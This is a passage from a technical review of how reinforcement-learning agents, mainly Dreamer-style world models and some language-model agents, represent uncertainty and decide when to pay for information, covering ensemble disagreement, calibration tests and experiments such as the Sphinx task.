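In another task, the agent made six pulls, choosing among eleven levers each time. One of the first ten levers gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the exact amount identified the best lever. The agent trained on rewards alone learned to pull the informative lever first but did not consistently use what it revealed. The prediction-trained agent learned the optimal policy. An agent can therefore give up reward for information without being able to use it, and counting how often it seeks information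 would not reveal the problem. Kuo and colleagues changed the training objective as a whole, so the result does not prove that the better belief caused the better policy.

### Two futures in one Gaussian

A Dreamer agent's latent variable also has to represent possible futures. In *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, Gavin Wong asks whether a single Gaussian can do this when the future could go either of two ways. The agent has to escape three predators. A nearby predator switches at random between chasing the agent and moving to intercept it. A Gaussian has only one peak, so it might average the two possibilities.

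Wong's baseline was DreamerV3 with Gaussian latent variables instead of categorical ones. The new version kept several latent samples, called particles, each with its own memory, so one could follow a chase while another followed an interception. Some versions also tried several actions per particle and kept only the branches that looked best. After a search of 150 runs, *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* compares the six best configurations on 100 fixed episodes with five random seeds. A perfect score is 0.

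| Version | Particles | Imagined steps | Score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 16 | −9.21 (0.80) |
| Baseline | 1 | 10 | −9.74 (0.79) |
| Particles | 2 | 10 | −8.79 (0.68) |
| Particles | 4 | 22 | −9.43 (1.57) |
| Particles with pruning, four actions each | 2 | 10 | −53.78 (12.14) |
| Particles with pruning | 8 | 22 | −26.84 (23.03) |

The agent with two particles beat the better baseline in four of the five seeds, but the average difference of 0.42 is smaller than either standard deviation. The agent with four particles did slightly worse than that baseline. In recordings of the games, the baseline agent tended to freeze briefly when a predator changed strategy, which Wong attributes to averaging the two futures.

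Wong did not examine the latent variable itself, so this explanation remains a guess. A single Gaussian does not have to average the futures, because the decoder could map positive values to a chase and negative values to an interception. Random samples would then produce each about half the time. Decoding many samples from one moment would show whether the model had learned this split. The game is fully observable, so any benefit came from better forecasts, not from a better belief about hidden state.

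The pruning rule favored branches with high ensemble disagreement. But the ensemble's members soon made nearly identical predictions, and removing the disagreement term changed little. If an exploring agent's ensemble converged in the same way, the agent could no longer use disagreement to identify what it had yet to learn.

### Imagined rollouts that drift towards familiar states

Berger and colleagues did the most thorough study of ensemble disagreement in RSSMs. They trained Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, making a one-legged robot hop, and making a two-legged robot run. They trained each agent with five random seeds, using both Gaussian and categorical latent variables. They also trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, and used the networks' disagreement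 to measure epistemic uncertainty.

To measure how wrong a rollout was, Berger and colleagues added a decoder that turned latent states into body positions. They then executed the rollout's actions in the simulator from the same starting position and compared the decoded body positions with the simulated ones at each step. The decoder had almost no effect on the agents' scores.

For each trained agent, they selected the ten states with the lowest disagreement (familiar) and the ten with the highest (unfamiliar), then generated ten 50-step rollouts from each state. Some unfamiliar states came from imagined rollouts in which the actions no longer fitted the body's movements, so "unfamiliar" did not simply mean that the agent had never visited the state.

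Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts while the error grew. It began high from unfamiliar starts but quickly fell to the same low level, even though the error kept growing. In comparison rollouts that received a real image before each prediction, the error stayed small from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones.

Berger and colleagues explain this by an attractor effect, in which imagined rollouts drift towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well. Suppose an imagined cheetah begins to tip over in a way that is rare in the training data. The model might predict that it is running normally again at the next step. Because the data contain many examples of normal running, the five networks then agree about the steps that follow. Their agreement indicates only that the next step from the current latent state is familiar, not whether the rollout should have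 reached that state.

This is a form of mistracking that ensemble disagreement cannot detect. Comparing the members' whole rollouts might work better, but only if those rollouts diverged from one another.

The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence that disagreement does not reliably track error. Berger and colleagues took the best of the five runs on each task, compressed its latent states into two dimensions, and plotted the direction they moved. Rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main flow of familiar ones. In a similar cheetah task, a model that predicted body positions directly became unstable instead. Berger and colleagues describe these plots as qualitative observations and leave a formal account of the mechanism to future work.

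Other processes could contribute to the pattern. The trained policy chose the actions in these rollouts, and a policy that has learned to keep a cheetah running will also steer an imagined one back towards normal running. Some of the fall in disagreement from unfamiliar starts is likely to be regression to the mean, because the researchers chose states with extreme values, which tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Neither process explains why disagreement stayed low from familiar starts as the error grew. However, the error accumulates over the whole rollout, while disagreement covers only a single step, so even a good model could show some of this difference.

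The imagined rollouts also overestimated reward on average, whereas predictions that used real images were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions are also the high-reward ones, because a trained agent spends most of its time performing well. Their tasks have dense rewards, so the agent earns something at nearly every step for running fast or keeping the pole up. If rewards were rare, most familiar states would earn nothing, and drifting towards them could make the model underestimate reward.

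This way of measuring reward may exaggerate the problem. In imagination, the policy reacts to each predicted state. The simulator replays the same actions without adjusting them to the body's actual state, so a small early difference can make the body fall. An agent that could see its surroundings would correct itself and might earn more reward. Dreamer also trains its actor on rollouts of only about 16 steps, which accumulate less error than rollouts of 50.

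### Whether the failure is general

Two later studies found that disagreement can fail in other ways, or work quite well, depending on the model and the situation. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tests PreJEPA, a model that predicts image features without an RSSM. Disagreement between five separately trained versions had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error when actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when actions were random. Predicted futures moved towards the training data, as in the RSSMs, but the results did not meet the criteria Vakalis had set in advance for an attractor. In two other types of model, the correlations between disagreement and error were 0.78 and 0.42.

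Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, tested whether uncertainty measures respond to a real change in the environment. They trained DreamerV3 in a maze with a sealed room, then opened the room. They scored each measure by the probability that it gave a random image of the new room higher uncertainty than a random image of a familiar area, so chance is 0.5. Three versions of ensemble disagreement scored 0.21, 0.21 and 0.33. They usually gave the new room lower uncertainty than familiar areas, perhaps because its walls looked like theirs. However, one of these measures scored 0.83 in EMERALD, a transformer world model.

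In another test, Wen and colleagues generated 48 rollouts of 40 random actions each. The imagined states moved well outside the region the model had experienced, yet the standard model's uncertainty score did not rise. Uncertainty also stayed too low under the attractor effect, although those rollouts moved towards familiar states. The rollouts in this test may have moved away because no trained policy steered them back.

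Their proposed remedy replaces the fixed 1% uniform component in DreamerV3's latent distributions with a share that depends on the amount of evidence $S$ behind a transition:

$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}$$

Here $W$ is fixed at 2. Under this formula, DreamerV3's fixed 1% is equivalent to 198 units of evidence for every transition, including those absent from its experience. Training pushes $S$ towards zero unless experience supports a higher value. The new measure scored 0.77 in the maze.

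An agent can also act on this measure of uncertainty. In one test, a policy entered a dead end whose walls had been repainted after training. It reached its goal in 190 steps with a rule that made it turn back when uncertainty stayed high, and in 362 steps without the rule. This was a single pair of runs, and the rule made the agent avoid the unfamiliar place rather than investigate it. Better uncertainty estimates can therefore make an agent explore more or less, depending on how its designer tells it to use them.

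### What this means for exploration bonuses

Many exploring agents treat disagreement as a reward, as *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) proposed. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, brought this idea to Dreamer with an agent called Plan2Explore. Its bonus is the variance of the predictions $\mu_k$ of $K=5$ networks around their average $\bar\mu$:

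$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the latent state. The agent learns in imagined rollouts to maximize this bonus over many steps, so it can plan a route to something new instead of finding it by chance. It then explores, adds the results to its data and retrains the model and the ensemble. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies the method to simulated driving.

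If imagined rollouts drift as Berger and colleagues describe, this bonus should undervalue some of the places where the model is most wrong. An imagined route might enter unfamiliar territory, jump to a familiar state and earn almost no bonus from then on. The agent would then expect to learn little from that route and might not take it. This is an inference, because Berger and colleagues trained their agents to earn task rewards, not to explore.

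The effect may be limited. Disagreement was high at the start of the unfamiliar rollouts, and even one step with a large bonus can attract an agent. Once it gets there, real images correct the latent state, and the new data improve the model. An exploring agent also collects more varied data than one that has learned to run well, so its rollouts may drift less. Sekar and colleagues found that the models Plan2Explore learned were good enough for it to perform later tasks nearly as well as a Dreamer agent trained with rewards. The agent probably explores the edges of what it knows but undervalues discoveries several steps further on.

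The overestimated reward could suppress information-seeking more directly. Suppose a robot does not know whether a door is locked, and its rollouts usually drift towards the familiar case where the door opens. Going straight to the door then looks almost as good as checking first, so the robot has less reason to check. Berger and colleagues did not test this either, and none of their tasks offered an action that served mainly to gather information.

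Even a perfect disagreement bonus does not measure the value of information about hidden state. Sekar and colleagues derive their bonus as an approximation to how much the next observation $o'$ would reveal about the correct parameters $w$ of the model:

$$I(o';w \mid s,a) = H(o' \mid s,a) - H(o' \mid w,s,a)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the observation, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the correct parameters. The second term includes uncertainty about the hidden state and randomness in the environment, so subtracting it removes both.

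In the tiger problem, the members of a well-trained ensemble would all predict that the next reading is equally likely to be "left" or "right". The disagreement bonus for listening would therefore be zero just when listening is most useful. The bonus can get an agent to listen while it is still learning how listening works, but it gives the agent no reason to listen afterwards.

### Checking a latent belief's calibration

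Measuring calibration requires the agent's probabilities for the hidden state. An RSSM does not provide these, because its latent distributions describe learned features rather than the hidden state itself. Researchers usually use simulator labels to train a probe, a small network that predicts the true state from the latent state.

A probe's result depends on which part of the latent state it reads. Vakalis tested six parts of a DreamerV3 model at four stages of training. Probes could consistently recover the task variable only from the parameters of the latent posterior. They failed at every stage on the memory $h$, a sample of $z$, and the two combined, and probing an average of up to 1,024 samples still did worse than probing the parameters. This is worrying for Dreamer because its actor receives $h$ and one sample. But the probes were mostly linear, and the nonlinear actor might be able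 to use information that they missed.

Another problem is that a probe measures what can be inferred from the agent's memory, which may differ from how the agent's own networks use it. Training pushes the probe toward calibrated probabilities whether or not the agent acts on them. For example, if the memory contains a trace of a faint sign that is right 70% of the time, a good probe would output 70%, even if the rest of the agent treated the sign as certain.

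A researcher can also measure a world model's belief from the model's own forecasts. In a maze where the reward is on either the left or the right, the researcher could start many imagined rollouts from one latent state, send them all to the left side and count how many find the reward. That fraction is the probability the model assigns to the reward being on the left, and it is also what the actor learns from. If the route is long, the count will mix errors in the belief with errors that build up during the rollout.

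With such probabilities, a researcher can draw a reliability curve, which plots how often states were true against the probabilities that the belief gave them. If a state given 90% is true in only 140 of 200 cases, the belief is overconfident at that level. For a continuous hidden state, such as the extent of wear on a bridge, one can calculate

$$u_t = \hat F_t(s_t)$$

where $\hat F_t$ is the probability that the belief gives to values up to and including the true value $s_t$. A calibrated belief produces values of $u_t$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. One that is too narrow produces too many near 0 and 1, because the truth too often lies in its tails.

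In *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025) ran this check on a model designed to output a belief over the actual hidden state. Its curve for a continuous state was close to ideal, although the model was trained without access to the true state. They also checked its accuracy by comparing its errors with those of a filter given the correct equations.

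The exact belief can be computed in a bridge-maintenance problem with five levels of damage. When the bridge was at the fourth level, the learned belief never gave that level the highest probability, and the exact belief did so only 7% of the time, because the observations rarely distinguished that level from the others. If the learned belief had been compared only with the true state, this limit of the evidence would have looked like a serious fault in the filter. In a railway problem, the learned belief was clearly worse than the exact belief, with a loss of 1.28 compared with 0.89.

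Simulation-based calibration is a related test that needs only samples from the belief. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced it for statistical software. The tester draws a hidden value at random, simulates observations from it, runs the filter and draws several samples from the resulting belief. The tester then records the true value's rank, which is the number of samples below it. With nine samples there are ten possible ranks, and over many repetitions each should occur 10% of the time. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) explains that a bell-shaped histogram of ranks indicates a belief that is too wide, while a U-shaped one suggests a belief that is too narrow.

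For a world-model agent, the choice of simulator determines which fault the test can find. If the real environment generates the observations, the ranks reflect errors in both the learned model and the filter. If the learned model generates them, the tester knows the latent values behind each image and can test separately whether the filter recovers them, without needing the true state of the environment. This second version should be able to detect the overly narrow beliefs that the conditioning gap produces, at least for Gaussian latent variables, whose values have a natural order.

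Evenly distributed ranks do not guarantee a sound belief. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (2022) points out that the test checks beliefs on average over many cases, not after a particular observation. A filter could be overconfident at junctions and underconfident in corridors, and the two errors could cancel out. Testing the junctions separately would reveal this, and junctions are also where seeking information matters most.

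*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) warns that testing each variable separately can miss errors in how the variables relate. In the earlier example of the key and the exit, a filter could give the correct 50% for each fact and still fail to represent that the red box and the left exit always go together. A test on the combination would reveal this error.

A model with a calibrated belief about the present can still make wrong forecasts. Vakalis tested three versions of a video-prediction model called LeWorldModel on the running cheetah. Probes could read the cheetah's current speed from the latent state, but the models' predictions of how different actions would affect the next five steps were less accurate than assuming that the actions made no difference. Five versions of PreJEPA did not fail this badly, although their predictions were still less accurate than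 readings from real images of the outcome. An agent decides whether to look by forecasting what it would see and do next, so those forecasts need to be tested along with its current belief.

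## Controlled experiments: agents that must pay for information

When an agent loses reward by making an observation, its choices show roughly how much it expects to gain from that observation. *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a small task with this choice, called Sphinx. An agent moves around an 8×8 grid with boxes in three corners and a sphinx in the fourth. One box, picked at random, contains a reward of 1, and opening any box ends the episode. Stepping next to the sphinx reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 and shows it the number of the box with the reward for a single time step.

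An agent that asks for the hint once and remembers it earns 0.8 after paying for it, while an agent that guesses averages 0.33. The hint therefore adds a net 0.47.

Two kinds of error can hide this value. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent assigns to its favorite box, $m$ the probability it expects to have of still knowing the hint when it reaches the boxes, and $c$ the price. If the agent would open its favorite box after forgetting the hint, it expects $m + (1-m)p - c$ from asking and $p$ from not asking. It should ask when

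$$m(1-p) > c$$

When asking for the hint deducts 0.2 from the reward, an agent with perfect memory will not ask if it assigns a probability above 0.8 to one box. Nothing in Sphinx favors any box before the hint, so this confidence is unfounded. The agent opens that box expecting a reward above 0.8 but receives 0.33 on average.

When the agent assigns each box a probability of 1/3, asking is worthwhile only if $m$ is above 0.3. An agent that would retain the hint less than 30% of the time, and guess otherwise, is right not to ask. But an agent that doesn't ask because it underestimates its memory loses up to 0.47 per episode, even though its belief about the boxes is perfectly calibrated. In every case the agent walks straight to a box, so its behavior looks the same to an observer.

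The errors also combine. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.65 to one box and expects to remember half of its hints will not ask for one, although neither error alone would stop it.

### How training discourages asking

A learning agent faces a further problem, because it has to discover what the hint means. At first it opens boxes at random whether or not it has asked, so asking lowers its average return from 0.33 to 0.13. Asking starts to pay only once the agent opens the right box after a hint more than 53% of the time. Until then, training pushes it to ask less, and the less it asks, the fewer chances it has to learn how to use the answer. Many agents stop asking altogether and settle for guessing. (Language models that learn to ask questions can fall into the same trap.)

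A higher price makes the trap deeper, as the task's rules imply:

| Price of the hint | Best return | Belief above which asking doesn't pay | Memory needed | Right boxes after a hint needed during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | none | none | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 15% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 30% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 45% | 63% |

An agent caught in this trap may correctly believe that it knows nothing about the boxes. If an agent learned by trial and error, its failure to ask is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence.

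Wang and colleagues designed a learner called Believer to escape the trap. It uses the true state during training but not afterwards. Training has three phases:

1. One network encodes the true state and another encodes what the agent can see. Together they learn to predict rewards and their own next codes. A penalty on information in the state code pushes everything visible into the other code, which the researchers then discard. In Sphinx, the state code needs to contain only which box is right.
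2. A variational autoencoder learns to predict that state code from the agent's history. The agent's belief is a set of samples from this prediction.
3. A policy learns from rewards, using the current observation and a summary of all the samples.

The first two phases begin with stored episodes in which the agent moved at random (3,000 for Sphinx), so the belief network can learn what a hint means before the policy starts paying for hints. A hint immediately makes the true state easier to predict, but it affects reward only several steps later, when the agent opens a box. The policy still has to learn to go where the belief indicates, but that is much easier than learning from reward alone what to remember.

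The researchers compared Believer with four other methods. One was a recurrent network trained on rewards alone. Two were actor-critic methods whose critic, the network that estimates returns, could see the true state during training. The fourth, a sequential variational autoencoder, learned its memory by predicting future observations and rewards. It is the closest of the four to an RSSM.

When the hint was free, every method learned a nearly optimal policy. At a price of 0.2, Believer still did, one of the actor-critic methods made some progress, and the rest did no better than guessing. At 0.3, only Believer learned to ask for the hint and then open the right box. The results are averages over five training runs. Since an agent cannot average more than 0.33 without using hints, the returns also indicate fairly well which agents were asking for them.

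Access to the true state cannot be the whole explanation, because both actor-critic methods had it too. The form of the belief also mattered. When Wang and colleagues made Believer predict the whole image of the true state instead of a compact code, it failed in Sphinx. Almost every pixel in that image is predictable without knowing which box is right, so very little of the training signal concerns the box. An RSSM can lose a small but decisive cue for the same reason. Believer also failed in Sphinx when its code included what the agent could already see.

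To inspect the beliefs, the researchers retrained Believer with a two-dimensional code. After a hint, the samples formed a single cluster, whose location depended on the box. Without a hint, they spread over all three clusters. The belief therefore represented uncertainty, though the plot does not show whether it gave each box the correct probability of 1/3.

Lying Sphinx tests whether an agent can collect uncertain evidence. Each answer reduces the agent's reward by 0.05, and half of the answers are random, so an answer is right two-thirds of the time. The agent should be 89% confident after two matching answers and 97% confident after three. Ignoring discounting and walking time, the best rule is to ask until one of the three boxes is two answers ahead of both others. This takes about four answers on average and gives an average return of about 0.71. An agent that became certain after the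 first answer would average 0.62. Believer again achieved higher returns than the other methods, but the comparison doesn't report how many answers each agent requested.

These experiments show that how an agent learns its belief can determine whether it learns to pay for information. They do not show the effect of overconfidence, because no version of Believer was deliberately made overconfident. In later work on robots, *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) also uses extra information during training, giving it to the value functions used to train robots to search for hidden objects.

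### When caution reduces measuring

Researchers had put prices on observations before Sphinx, mostly to find out whether agents could learn to use fewer of them. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and Crowley (2020) describe an agent that learns a policy and a state estimator together. It pays for measurements at first, then gradually relies on its estimator instead, without harming the policy. *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021) found that agents balancing a pole could also learn to skip measurements, and that they earned much more reward than they would have by measuring at every step. In both studies, the agents' beliefs and measuring changed together during training, so the experiments do not show which change caused the other.

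In *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023) study an agent that knows only a range for each event's probability and plans for the worst case within that range. They prove that a wider range can make the agent measure less.

Suppose an agent is in either a lucky state or an unlucky one. A risky action earns 10 points in the lucky state and loses 10 in the unlucky one, a safe action earns 0, and a measurement that reveals the state deducts 1. If the probability of the unlucky state is really 0.5, measuring gains 4 points on average. A pessimistic planner that knows only that the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.8 will assume 0.8 and still measure, expecting to gain 1 point. If the range extends to 0.95, the planner will assume 0.95 and decide that measuring isn't worthwhile. It will then take the safe action and give up the 4 points, as an overconfident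 planner might.

As a remedy, Krale and colleagues propose measurement leniency. The agent still chooses its other actions for the worst case, but it may take extra measurements that are worthwhile under a less pessimistic model. They prove that this can reduce performance by only a bounded amount. The approach is useful when a designer wants an agent to be cautious in its other actions but not in gathering information.

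### Stop or guess

Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, tested whether giving a policy an explicit measure of uncertainty improves its decision about when to stop gathering information. RWKV is a recurrent network that, like a transformer, can process a whole training sequence in parallel. The experiment was a pilot that used a simplified version of RWKV's memory instead of the full network.

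Each episode has a hidden label, −1 or +1, and a hidden noise level $\sigma$ between 0.3 and 1.2. At every step the agent sees the label plus random noise. It can then wait for another observation, which earns a reward of −0.05, or guess the label, which earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. Waiting is a clearer sign of information-seeking here than listening in the tiger problem, because a blind guess earns 0 on average, so an agent that expected to learn nothing would guess at once.

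The same observation can warrant very different beliefs depending on the noise. For a known noise level $\sigma$, a reading of 1 gives odds of $e^{2/\sigma^2}$ in favor of the label +1, so that label is nearly certain when $\sigma$ is 0.3 but only 80% likely when $\sigma$ is 1.2. The agent has to judge the noise from how much its readings vary. It should never wait once it is more than 97.5% sure, because even a perfect observation would then add less than 0.05.

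Xiao compared an agent without memory, one with a plain recurrent summary of the evidence, and one whose policy received a running mean and a separate measure of uncertainty. The last column gives results for noise levels from 1.2 to 1.8, which the agents had not encountered in training. Figures in brackets show the spread over three training runs.

| Agent | Mean return | Hardest training noise | Harder noise than in training |
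|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 (0.006) | 0.809 (0.018) | 0.630 (0.008) |
| Plain summary | 0.924 (0.008) | 0.820 (0.021) | 0.643 (0.011) |
| Explicit uncertainty | 0.919 (0.013) | 0.822 (0.030) | 0.650 (0.015) |

The plain summary had the best mean return. Explicit uncertainty did better only when the noise was hardest, and by less than the spread between runs. The agent without memory scored only slightly below both, so memory can't help much on this task.

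Xiao measured calibration as the average gap between how sure each agent was when it guessed and how often it was right. For both agents with memory, the gap was about 0.025 at familiar noise levels. At harder levels it was much larger, and the explicit measure of uncertainty barely reduced it, from 0.164 to 0.160. A policy can thus receive a measure of uncertainty and still be badly calibrated in unfamiliar conditions.

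In one variation, Xiao trained the agent's mean and uncertainty to match the correct belief, calculated from the simulator. This agent seemed to decide sooner, and under harder noise it had a lower return (0.634) and a larger calibration gap (0.170). The differences are small, but they contrast with Believer's success with true states. True states helped Believer learn what an answer meant, whereas here the meaning of a reading was obvious and the agent had to learn how far to trust it. Training on the correct belief for mild noise doesn't teach an agent what to believe when the noise gets worse.

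Xiao also tracked how long agents waited. As the noise rose, the waiting time of the agent with explicit uncertainty increased more smoothly. This links the form of the belief to information-seeking, but the experiment did not vary the agents' confidence while holding everything else fixed.

### A robot with hidden sensors and changed dynamics

A filter can also go wrong because the environment no longer behaves as it did in training. In *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, Banerjee and Goan (2026) argue that such a change is especially dangerous when some of the state is hidden. A robot that drifts off course may have misjudged its position or have a loose wheel. It needs to know its position to diagnose the wheel, but it can't work out its position without knowing how the wheel behaves.

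Researchers tested the idea on Walker2D, a standard simulation of a two-legged robot. They trained the robot under normal conditions, then hid some of its sensors, delayed its actions or made its torso heavier, and finally combined a hidden sensor with a physical change. In one severe case, hiding sensors alone reduced performance by 19% and a physical change alone reduced it by 27%. Together they reduced it by 77%, well above the 46% sum of the separate losses.

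Banerjee and Goan counted the combined loss as meaningfully larger than the sum if the excess reached 5% of normal performance. This happened in about 13% of the 120 configurations, including about 23% of those with delayed actions and 9% of those without.

The excess could arise without confusion about the state. A walking robot can absorb two small disturbances separately but fall, and lose all its speed, when they come together. Banerjee and Goan did not measure what the robot's memory encoded about its position or its dynamics, so the experiment does not show whether confusion about the state caused the excess.

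The robot's policy was a recurrent network trained directly on rewards, with no world model to plan with. The researchers trained five small networks to predict the robot's movements, but only to monitor it. They combined these networks' errors with a term for missing information to get a score, $\kappa$, for how entangled the two kinds of uncertainty were. The missing-information term comes from the experiment's settings, including the share of hidden sensors and the length of the delay. A one-step delay adds 0.3 to the score whatever happens to the robot, which accounts for most of the average of 0.33 when only the delay was present. The score's rise under combined faults is therefore partly built into its formula.

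Banerjee and Goan propose a policy that would respond to a high $\kappa$ by making diagnostic movements, such as shifting weight to find the loose wheel, but they did not run it. They explain that the monitoring networks stay fixed after training and so could not learn from the results of such movements, and they suggest adding a second set of networks that keeps learning. The study gives a reason to want information-seeking under combined faults, but no evidence that an agent with a wrong belief seeks too little information or that the proposed policy would help.

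### Close to a direct test

A direct test would alter the confidence of a Dreamer-type filter's beliefs and count the agent's information-gathering actions. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this, though several have done part of it.

*Worth Another Look* (Kang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts the actions of an agent that inspects a photograph or sonar image on a limited budget. The agent can search for one type of object, crop or enhance the picture, or stop. A small recurrent world model predicts how much each search will improve the detections, and a planner compares that gain with a penalty for searching. When the planner looks only one step ahead, it never crops, because a crop finds nothing until the agent searches the enlarged view. With three steps, it can plan the crop and the search together.

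With a large budget, the agent often stopped when it had enough left for another search. It did so in 86.5% of episodes on one set of underwater images. Kang and colleagues then lowered the price when plenty of budget remained and added a rule that forced further searches for types of object the agent had not yet looked for. On all eight datasets, early stopping fell to 8% or less and detection improved. Part of the fall in early stopping is automatic, because the rule forces the agent to keep searching.

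The experiments varied the price and the planning rule, but not the model's confidence. Forecast quality was not clearly related to how often the agent stopped early. On two of the datasets, the agent stopped early in about 65% of episodes, even though its five-step forecasts were good on one and worse than assuming no change on the other. Spending more on information also did not always improve results. On another dataset, a fixed schedule of four searches scored 0.563, while the learned planner spent more and scored about 0.52.

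*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that drives a simulated car. The agent has an RSSM, and its planner gives a bonus for ensemble disagreement. The researchers trained a probe to detect obstacles from the latent state and scored it by the probability that a scene with an obstacle gets a higher reading than one without. The probe scored 0.85 when the model had just seen an image, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.52, which is close to chance. The car avoided no obstacles when it lacked direct access to their coordinates and the aids built on those coordinates.

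The finding comes from one trained model, and part of the decline may have occurred because the probe was trained only on states that included a real image. If the decline is real, the model has a sound filter but a faulty forecast, which would lead an agent to undervalue looking. But the car had no action just for looking, and the researchers did not vary the filter's confidence.

Other studies change the agent's objective. *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a reward for information gain to Dreamer, which can increase exploration without correcting any belief. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), information gain helped a Dreamer agent explore deterministic environments but worked less well in random ones. The agent also got stuck on trivial novelty, because its world model kept producing small changes in its learned states that seemed new but didn't lead to real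 exploration. Experiments should therefore measure exploration by what the agent does in the environment rather than by its own novelty score.

### The missing experiment

Sphinx would be a good starting point, but in the original the warranted belief before asking is always 1/3, so the agent cannot be underconfident. To allow for underconfidence, some episodes could begin with a free clue that points to one box and is right either 70% or 85% of the time. The experimenter would then temper the agent's belief with a power $\beta$, as in the tiger problem. The table gives the resulting belief in the indicated box and the best action given that belief, when a hint costs 0.2.

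| Free clue | True worth of the hint | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.33, asks | 0.33, asks | 0.33, asks |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.10 | 0.52, asks | 0.70, asks | 0.92, doesn't ask |
| Right 85% of the time | −0.05 | 0.63, asks | 0.85, doesn't ask | 0.98, doesn't ask |

A calibrated agent should ask for the hint after the 70% clue but not after the 85% clue. Overconfidence should stop it asking after the 70% clue once $\beta$ passes about 1.35, and underconfidence should make it ask after the 85% clue once $\beta$ falls below about 0.86. Without a clue, tempering changes nothing, so any change in that row would mean the manipulation had damaged something else. The hint is perfectly reliable, so it stays decisive at any $\beta$.

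A Dreamer agent's belief is hard to change because it has no single number for confidence. A first version of the experiment could calculate the belief over the three boxes exactly, temper it, and give it to both the actor and the imagined rollouts. That would test whether confidence changes the agent's information-seeking, but with a belief the agent had not learned. A second version could alter the learned filter, for example by replacing the RSSM with Becker and Neumann's Kalman-based model or by changing the KL weights.

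Swapping filters also changes how well the model remembers and predicts, so the experimenter would have to measure the result, for example by counting how many imagined rollouts find the reward in the indicated box. The experimenter could also vary the quality of a belief by representing it with particles and changing their number, which the method in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) would allow. But using too few particles introduces its own distortion. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) notes that a simulated future belief with a single particle looks completely certain, which makes the action leading to it seem far more informative than it is.

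Several controls would separate the explanations that earlier experiments leave open:

- Training should begin with a free hint and raise the price later. Every method in Sphinx learned to use a free hint, so a later refusal to ask could not come from never having learned what it means.
- A statue that costs as much as the sphinx but reveals nothing would show whether the agent pays for information or just wanders.
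- In some test episodes, the experimenter should place the agent next to the sphinx and record how often it then opens the right box. This measures its memory, which determines whether asking is worthwhile.
- In another condition, the belief about the boxes should stay correct while the imagined sphinx gives random answers. If the agent stops asking even without a clue, a bad forecast is enough to suppress information-seeking.
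- In a reversible version, a wrong box would cost 0.05 and the episode would continue. Opening boxes at once would then average at least 0.95, so no agent should pay 0.2 for the hint.

The experimenter should also alter the belief both after training, with the actor fixed, and during training, so that the actor can adapt. Altering it after training shows how the existing policy responds to confidence. If the difference disappears when the actor also learns from real episodes, the actor has learned to correct for the filter. If the difference persists when the actor learns only from imagined rollouts, that is probably because the rollouts contain the same error, so the actor cannot learn from them to correct it.

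If the rollout counts confirmed that the belief had changed, a null result would suggest that the actor's choice to ask depends on something other than the belief, such as a habit tied to the start of an episode. This is possible in Dreamer because its actor never receives the belief itself.

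## Language-model agents: belief tracking and the questions they ask

A language-model agent gathers information by asking a person questions, searching records or looking around a simulated building. Its belief lies in the text of the conversation so far, including its own notes, and in the activations the network computes from that text. Unlike a Dreamer agent, it usually has no latent filter trained to predict the next observation and learns from actual conversations instead of imagined rollouts. Findings about these agents therefore apply to RSSMs only by analogy, to the extent that the same mechanism could operate in both.

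With a language-model agent, a researcher can ask the model to write down its belief after each observation, or let something else update the belief, which is hard to do with an RSSM. The written belief may still differ from whatever the model acts on.

### Information self-locking

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, studied agents rewarded only at the end of a conversation. They describe a failure in which the agent asks questions that reveal little and makes poor use of the answers. Each weakness keeps training from correcting the other, so they call the failure information self-locking.

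The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on two tasks. In preference estimation, the agent must infer how much weight a user gives to each of several film attributes. It knows every film's score on each attribute. At each turn it picks two films and two or three attributes, and the user says which film is better on those attributes alone. The agent then writes down a new estimate of the user's weights. In medical questioning, the agent reads a short case description and a question with four possible answers. It questions a simulated patient and, after each reply, gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1.

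Because asking and updating happen in separate turns, the researchers could score them separately:

| Task | Score for the question | Score for belief tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation | 1 if each film beats the other on at least one chosen attribute, otherwise 0 | Change in similarity between the estimated and true weights |
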